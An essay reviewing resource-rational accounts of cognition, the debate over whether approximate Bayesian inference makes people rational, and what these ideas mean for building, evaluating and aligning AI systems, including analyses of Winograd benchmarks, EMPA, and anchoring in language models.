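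In the 2024 experiment, 200 people learned online which of three keys earned a reward for each of three pictures, usually with two seconds to respond. Most blocks showed each picture 30 times. Each of the three tasks compared a control condition with one that encouraged compression, for instance by showing some pictures more often or by letting several keys work for the same picture. Average and maximum rewards were equal in both conditions, so motivation should not explain a difference. Lai and Gershman found that people were biased towards the keys they pressed most often across all pictures. This bias was stronger when the best keys overlapped between pictures and when the memory load was higher. Under time pressure, people used less information about the picture and relied even more on their most frequent keys. Learning models with no penalty for complexity could not reproduce these results,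 including one with a separate working memory.

It is less clear what people are economising on. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) note that paying attention to context takes both mental effort and time, so a study of mental effort has to separate the two, which time pressure alone cannot do. The mathematics comes from an existing theory, rate-distortion theory, which describes the best use of a limited communication channel. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* lists other applications of it to visual memory, perception and task switching.

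### Is an approximately Bayesian mind rational?

Advocates of resource rationality say such errors result from using limited resources well. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), the philosopher Arnon Levy argues that this does not make people rational in the sense that matters to most Bayesian philosophers. Epistemic rationality concerns what to believe given the evidence, and instrumental rationality concerns what to do given one's goals. On the Bayesian view of epistemic rationality, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly.

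Levy's main example is a tower of toy bricks. According to one influential model, people judge whether such a tower will fall by running a few rough mental simulations. But in a 2020 experiment, people rated some combinations of events, such as the tower falling and the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones, as more probable than one of the events alone. A combination can't be more probable than any of its parts. Defenders of the model replied that people save effort by simulating only some of the bricks. Levy is willing to accept this explanation, but the judgments it explains are still fallacious.

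In *Approximating Bayes?* (2025), Levy questions the claim that the mind is approximately rational. Levy examines three things it might mean to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all three. Levy argues that people normally call a method an approximation if somebody chose it as an easier substitute, or if it comes close to the right answer. A physicist's method of running thousands of simulations meets both conditions, but when a mind runs only a few, it usually meets neither, because nobody chose the method and the answer may be far off. If Levy is right, cognitive scientists lose one of their main reasons for starting from the Bayesian ideal and working down towards mechanisms.

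Levy's first condition seems too strict, because evolution or practice can fit a method that needs little computation to a problem without anyone choosing it, as Gershman and colleagues proposed in 2015. The second condition is more convincing, as the drive to the airport shows. Choosing by one sample can be a sensible way to act but is a terrible basis for belief, since a driver who has imagined only a clear bridge will feel certain that it is clear when the evidence supports only 70 percent confidence. Vul and colleagues accept that a few samples give a poor estimate of the probability and claim only that they are enough to choose an action. Levy therefore regards resource rationality as a change of subject. It is a form of instrumental rationality, concerned with the best use of limited means, and showing that people have it would not show that their beliefs are justified.

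Comparing people with an ideal also exposes departures that researchers can investigate, which is why Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that optimality claims are useful. Mistakes reveal more about how a mind works than correct answers, which any good method will reach. Similarly, two students who give the same wrong answer arouse more suspicion of cheating than two who give the same right one. Researchers need to work out the ideal answer before they can measure a departure from it. They can then look for a limit that would explain the departure, add it to the model and study whatever discrepancy remains, much as astronomers found Neptune by trying to explain discrepancies in Uranus's orbit.

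Fleig-Goldstein's main example is the sorting of objects into categories. An ideal learner would weigh every possible grouping, which is impractical because even ten objects allow more than 100,000. People depart from this ideal in two ways. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, and about 10 percent of people choose a grouping with a probability of 10 percent, although everyone should choose the most probable one. Sanborn and colleagues reproduced both departures with a sampler that keeps just one randomly drawn grouping at each step. Thomas Icard then found in simulations that keeping ten groupings works better, which raised the question of why people seem to keep one. His tentative answer was that keeping a second grouping takes extra resources and improves the results only slightly. The improvement justifies those resources only if they are worth less than 1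 or 2 percent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction.

That cost may be real, or it may just be a number that rescues the theory. The method that led Le Verrier to Neptune also led him to search for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. Fleig-Goldstein says the cost needs to improve predictions in other tasks, and leaves this to future research. A sampling model of anchoring has already gone somewhat further by reproducing the finding that paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring when they come up with the first number themselves, but not when the experimenter supplies it. Fleig-Goldstein also concedes that many different limits could explain the same departure from the ideal, and that the mind may be doing something other than approximating the ideal, which is close to Levy's objection.

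This defence does not refute Levy's conclusion about belief. A successful sampling model can explain how people arrive at a wrong answer without showing that they were entitled to believe it. Levy cites Gershman's book for the idea that biases arise because the mind falls well short of exact Bayesian inference, so the two agree on much of the psychology. The research method also remains useful, because it does not depend on people being rational. Fleig-Goldstein thinks nobody can yet say whether human thinking is well adapted, and expects the limits that researchers find along the way to outlast the assumption of optimality. Similarly, the discovery of Neptune relied on Newton's theory but still held after Einstein replaced that theory.

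## What the argument means for building and judging AI

### What became of the book's examples

Gershman wrote in 2021 that AI systems each did one thing superbly and little else, with AlphaGo as his main example. He added that a learning program could fail badly even within its specialty if the objects changed colour or the rules changed slightly. He thought such programs lacked common sense, meaning the background beliefs and ability to make inferences that let people adapt to an endless variety of problems.

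Most of his evidence concerned language. Google Translate turned "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" into a German sentence in which the canyon is flying. In "The box is in the pen", a test sentence from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, it translated "pen" as *Stift*, a writing tool. In a puzzle from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and the reader must work out who "they" are in each case. Gershman also tried an image-captioning system on family photographs. It mistook a notebook he was holding for a cup, and a sheet of paper for a laptop.

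Winograd's puzzles were already a doubtful example when the book came out in 2021. By 2019, programs were solving over 90 percent of one set of them, and researchers had built a harder collection called WinoGrande. People scored 94 percent on it, and a program scored 79.1 percent. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later scores, including 87.5 percent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 is a language model, an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that WinoGrande proved easier for language models than expected, but success in English may not carry over to other languages.

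Machines have had more mixed results with Bar-Hillel's "pen". Google Translate and DeepL have translated it into Italian as *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen, but GPT-4 chose the writing tool. Choosing between the senses of a word used to be a separate task with its own programs. Navigli writes in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that language models have blurred the line between this task and general language understanding, and that some researchers now consider the task obsolete. General models that take both pictures and text have also replaced the kind of captioning system Gershman used, so we can't judge current machines by its mistakes.

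Machines have also become much broader. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October 2026, agents completed without human help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. But agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs and only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,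 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Breadth of ability no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did in 2021. Gershman's claim about brains can still hold, because it was about achieving breadth with little data, energy and time. Language models became broad by learning from vast amounts of text, so they were less constrained by data. It is now more useful to compare how much data and computation people and machines need.

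### Building assumptions in, or learning them

The mushroom learner could generalise only because it assumed something before it saw any labels. Engineers can write such assumptions into a system or supply enough data for the system to learn them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which Gershman co-wrote, argues for machines that build models of the world as people do. In one of its examples, the video game Frostbite, a network can learn which moves earn points without learning how the game works. The article conjectures that a competent human player could switch to a new goal with little or no practice, because a model of the game is useful for any goal.

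Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, applied this idea in a program called EMPA. The group, which included Gershman, compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. The games showed objects as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a door by its appearance. EMPA assumes that a game contains a few kinds of object, that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that the same contact always has the same effect. It scores possible sets of rules with Bayes' rule and plans by simulating the most probable set. It also deliberately touches objects it hasn't touched before, to find out what they do.

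The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player won by the number of levels won per step. Winning all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005. In the game Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA scored slightly higher than that and matched the median person. DDQN, a standard deep-learning player that learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward, needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no others within a million. Even if only the first 250,000 steps count, its score is 0.4 × 2 ÷ 250,000, less than 1/1,500 of EMPA's.

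EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's curiosity-driven exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed about as often as DDQN.

These differences are large, but EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to see. It also described games in a subset of the language that the games were written in. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, and EMPA gave them all the same prior. Its bias about the rules therefore came from what the language could not express, much as the mushroom learner's bias came from considering only six of 256 rules. For example, EMPA could not represent a rule in which contact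 between two objects has an effect only half the time. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely. They also point out that DDQN was not designed to learn as quickly as possible.

Counting steps from the start of the game also makes people look like more efficient learners than they are, because it leaves out the evolution, childhood and culture that gave them their assumptions. A language model likewise starts a new task after learning from an enormous amount of text. The posterior from one stage of learning can serve as the prior for the next, so choosing between building assumptions in and learning them is partly choosing when the learning happens. Tsividis and colleagues leave open which approach is better for machines.

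What a system learns from all that data depends on what its training rewards. Han, Pari, Gershman and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, that predicting text teaches a model the wrong assumptions for reasoning. For example, a model that reads "5+3=8; 2+1=3" can improve its predictions by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add.

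To separate reasoning from memory, the researchers gave six models the rules of two obscure programming languages, with worked examples, and asked for programs that are easy to write in Python. The models averaged about 12 percent accuracy in the harder language and 29 percent in the other, Befunge. With enough examples, most could print two-letter words in Befunge, but they almost never computed factorials correctly. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training with rewards for solving reasoning problems, did far better than the other models in the harder language. It copied a string correctly 95 percent of the time, while no other model exceeded 9 percent. But it sorted a list of five items correctly only 1 percent of the time.

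A second experiment used Go on a small board. One program learned from scratch by being rewarded for winning. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained on rewards, with a penalty for straying from what it had imitated. The program that started from scratch won 66 percent of the games between the two when the penalty was mild and 92 percent when it was strict. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two could end up playing equally well. The result shows that penalizing a program for straying from a poor starting point holds it back, but it doesn't show that imitation does lasting harm.

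The paper proposes training models on rewards from the beginning, using small artificial tasks because a random search through ordinary language would almost never find a good argument. It also proposes giving the model a short working memory and a separate store of knowledge, so that it has fewer coincidental patterns to exploit. If this worked, limiting the model's resources would give it a helpful inductive bias. The paper acknowledges three possible problems: reward training takes a lot of computation, skills from artificial tasks may not transfer, and knowledge may be inseparable from reasoning. Moreover, o1, the best performer in the tests, was trained in the sequence the paper criticises, text prediction followed by rewards. The tested models also date from 2024, and OpenAI's results from 2026 suggest that if this sequence has a limit, the tests did not find it.

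### What the brain can teach engineers

EMPA borrows from psychology, but Gershman is more sceptical about borrowing from the brain's biology. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

One of Gershman's cases is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images that Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in an early form in 1980, drawing on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cells in the visual cortex. The network applies the same small detector at every position in an image. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 25 adjustable weights and fits into 576 positions in a 28 by 28 image, so a separate detector for each position would bring the total to 14,400 weights. Using the same detector everywhere made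 the network practical, but it contradicted the biology from the start. Hubel and Wiesel had already found that neighbouring cells responded to areas of different shapes and sizes, from 4 to 10 degrees across, and that some responded to only one eye.

Gershman's other main case is temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from changes in its own predictions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published accounts of animal learning in 1981 and 1990 that relied on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used this method. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they would have found the method by 1981. Between the two accounts, they clarified the problem a learner has to solve. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since researchers can take a decade to get an idea from data they already have.

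Gershman proposes a weaker test, convergence, in place of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. In his example, engineers developed random sampling to estimate probabilities, and neuroscientists later proposed that the brain's noisy activity does the same. Convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, but it can help engineers choose between candidates that existing benchmarks don't separate.

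The book's two principles give engineers reasons to choose assumptions that suit the problem and to use computation where it helps most. They don't imply that human assumptions or shortcuts suit a machine with different data and hardware.

### Reading a machine's mistakes

In the interview with John, Gershman described his central question as how well a rationally designed system could perform under its constraints. The same question applies to judging machines. An error should be interpreted in light of the system's data, its training objective and the resources it had for the task, because a problem with any of these can produce the same wrong answer.

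Suppose "pen" means a writing tool in 99 of every 100 sentences. A translator that cannot use the rest of the sentence does best by always choosing that meaning, even though it will get Bar-Hillel's sentence wrong. If a system that can use context makes the same mistake, the mistake has a different cause. Its training text may have included too little about the sizes of boxes and pens, its training may have rewarded fluent sentences over accurate ones, or it may have had too little time to compute. Engineers can change one of these at a time and see when the error disappears. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, so they find it hard to tell whether an error comes from an unusual prior or a demanding calculation.

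György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why the leading systems of 2025 still made mistakes on easy deduction problems. They blame the training objective, which rewards a system for doing well on average. By that standard, a program that gets one addition in a thousand wrong is nearly perfect, even though it hasn't learned to add. They want researchers to aim for correct answers on every input.

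Errors that resemble human ones are harder to interpret. Language models show anchoring, for example, as people did in Tversky and Kahneman's rigged-wheel experiment. The cause may be a constraint that the models share with people, or the models may have learned the bias from text that people wrote.

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that language models share a constraint with human working memory, since both take in information in sequence. In most language models, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it, so early words can influence everything after them. They offer three theorems: such a model must favour what comes first, an anchor placed before a question must affect the answer, and exactly removing order effects takes an impractical amount of computation.

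The proofs don't support such strong conclusions. The first proof adds up the attention each word receives, meaning how much it contributes to the processing of itself and later words, and concludes that earlier words always receive more. This follows if later words divide their attention evenly, but the stated assumptions don't require that. In a three-word text, if the second word attends almost entirely to itself and the third almost entirely to the second, the second word receives about twice as much attention as the first. The paper also counts any change in the output when the order is reversed as a bias towards the first item, so it would count a model that favoured the last item as biased towards the first.

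The theorem about anchors relies on a formula that can give impossible values. For a typical model, it multiplies the 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by the information the anchor carries. An anchor that is one of two equally likely numbers carries at most one bit, yet the formula implies that the answer contains at least 1.6 bits about it. Wu and colleagues call the formula a rough estimate, but it can't serve as a lower limit. As for computation, averaging over every order of eight items does take 40,320 runs, but a program could sort the items alphabetically first and give the same answer for every order after a single run. It might still favour the items that come first alphabetically.

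The experiments are more informative. The researchers gave 12 models 200 anchoring questions each and reported anchoring rates between 38 and 51 percent for the six they listed. Among 289 people they tested, an anchor had more effect when it came before some background information than after it. Among another 175, the anchor's position mattered more when they had to remember six digits instead of two.

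Wu and colleagues say the first human result confirms their theory's prediction of a difference between 0.35 and 0.55 standard deviations. The part of the formula fitted to language models contributes only about 0.05. A constant calibrated on earlier studies of people multiplies this by roughly 7 to 11, so the prediction comes mostly from human data. The result also doesn't clearly match the prediction. The paper reports a difference of 0.52, but its averages (0.51 and 0.68) and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) imply about 0.8, which is outside the predicted range.

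The study also cannot show whether the bias comes from a shared constraint or from imitation. All 12 models learned from human writing, and the questions came from a well-known psychology experiment that their training text may well have discussed. A better test would train the same kind of model on artificial text that contains no anchoring. If the bias still appeared, human habits could not be the cause. Researchers could also take a model that reads in both directions and train it on ordinary human text, to see whether imitation is enough to produce the bias. Until someone runs these tests, anchoring in language models is weak evidence for Gershman's prediction that systems under the same limits will make the same errors. The limits also differ, since a person can hold about four items in working memory, while a language model can draw on thousands of words at once.

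### Inferring what people want

Other researchers have applied resource rationality to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite the 2015 article by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum among the sources of the idea, but this application is not Gershman's. They ask how a system can infer what people want from behaviour that includes mistakes. If a driver misses the last exit before a traffic jam, a system that assumes people choose well will infer that the driver wanted to sit in traffic. Treating mistakes as random noise doesn't solve this, because human errors are systematic. The system also can't simply learn people's wishes and errors together, because the same late arrival could come from someone who wanted to be on time but made a mistake or from someone who meant to be late. Zhi-Xuan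 and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, which narrows down the errors they are likely to make. Such a system would also give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer.
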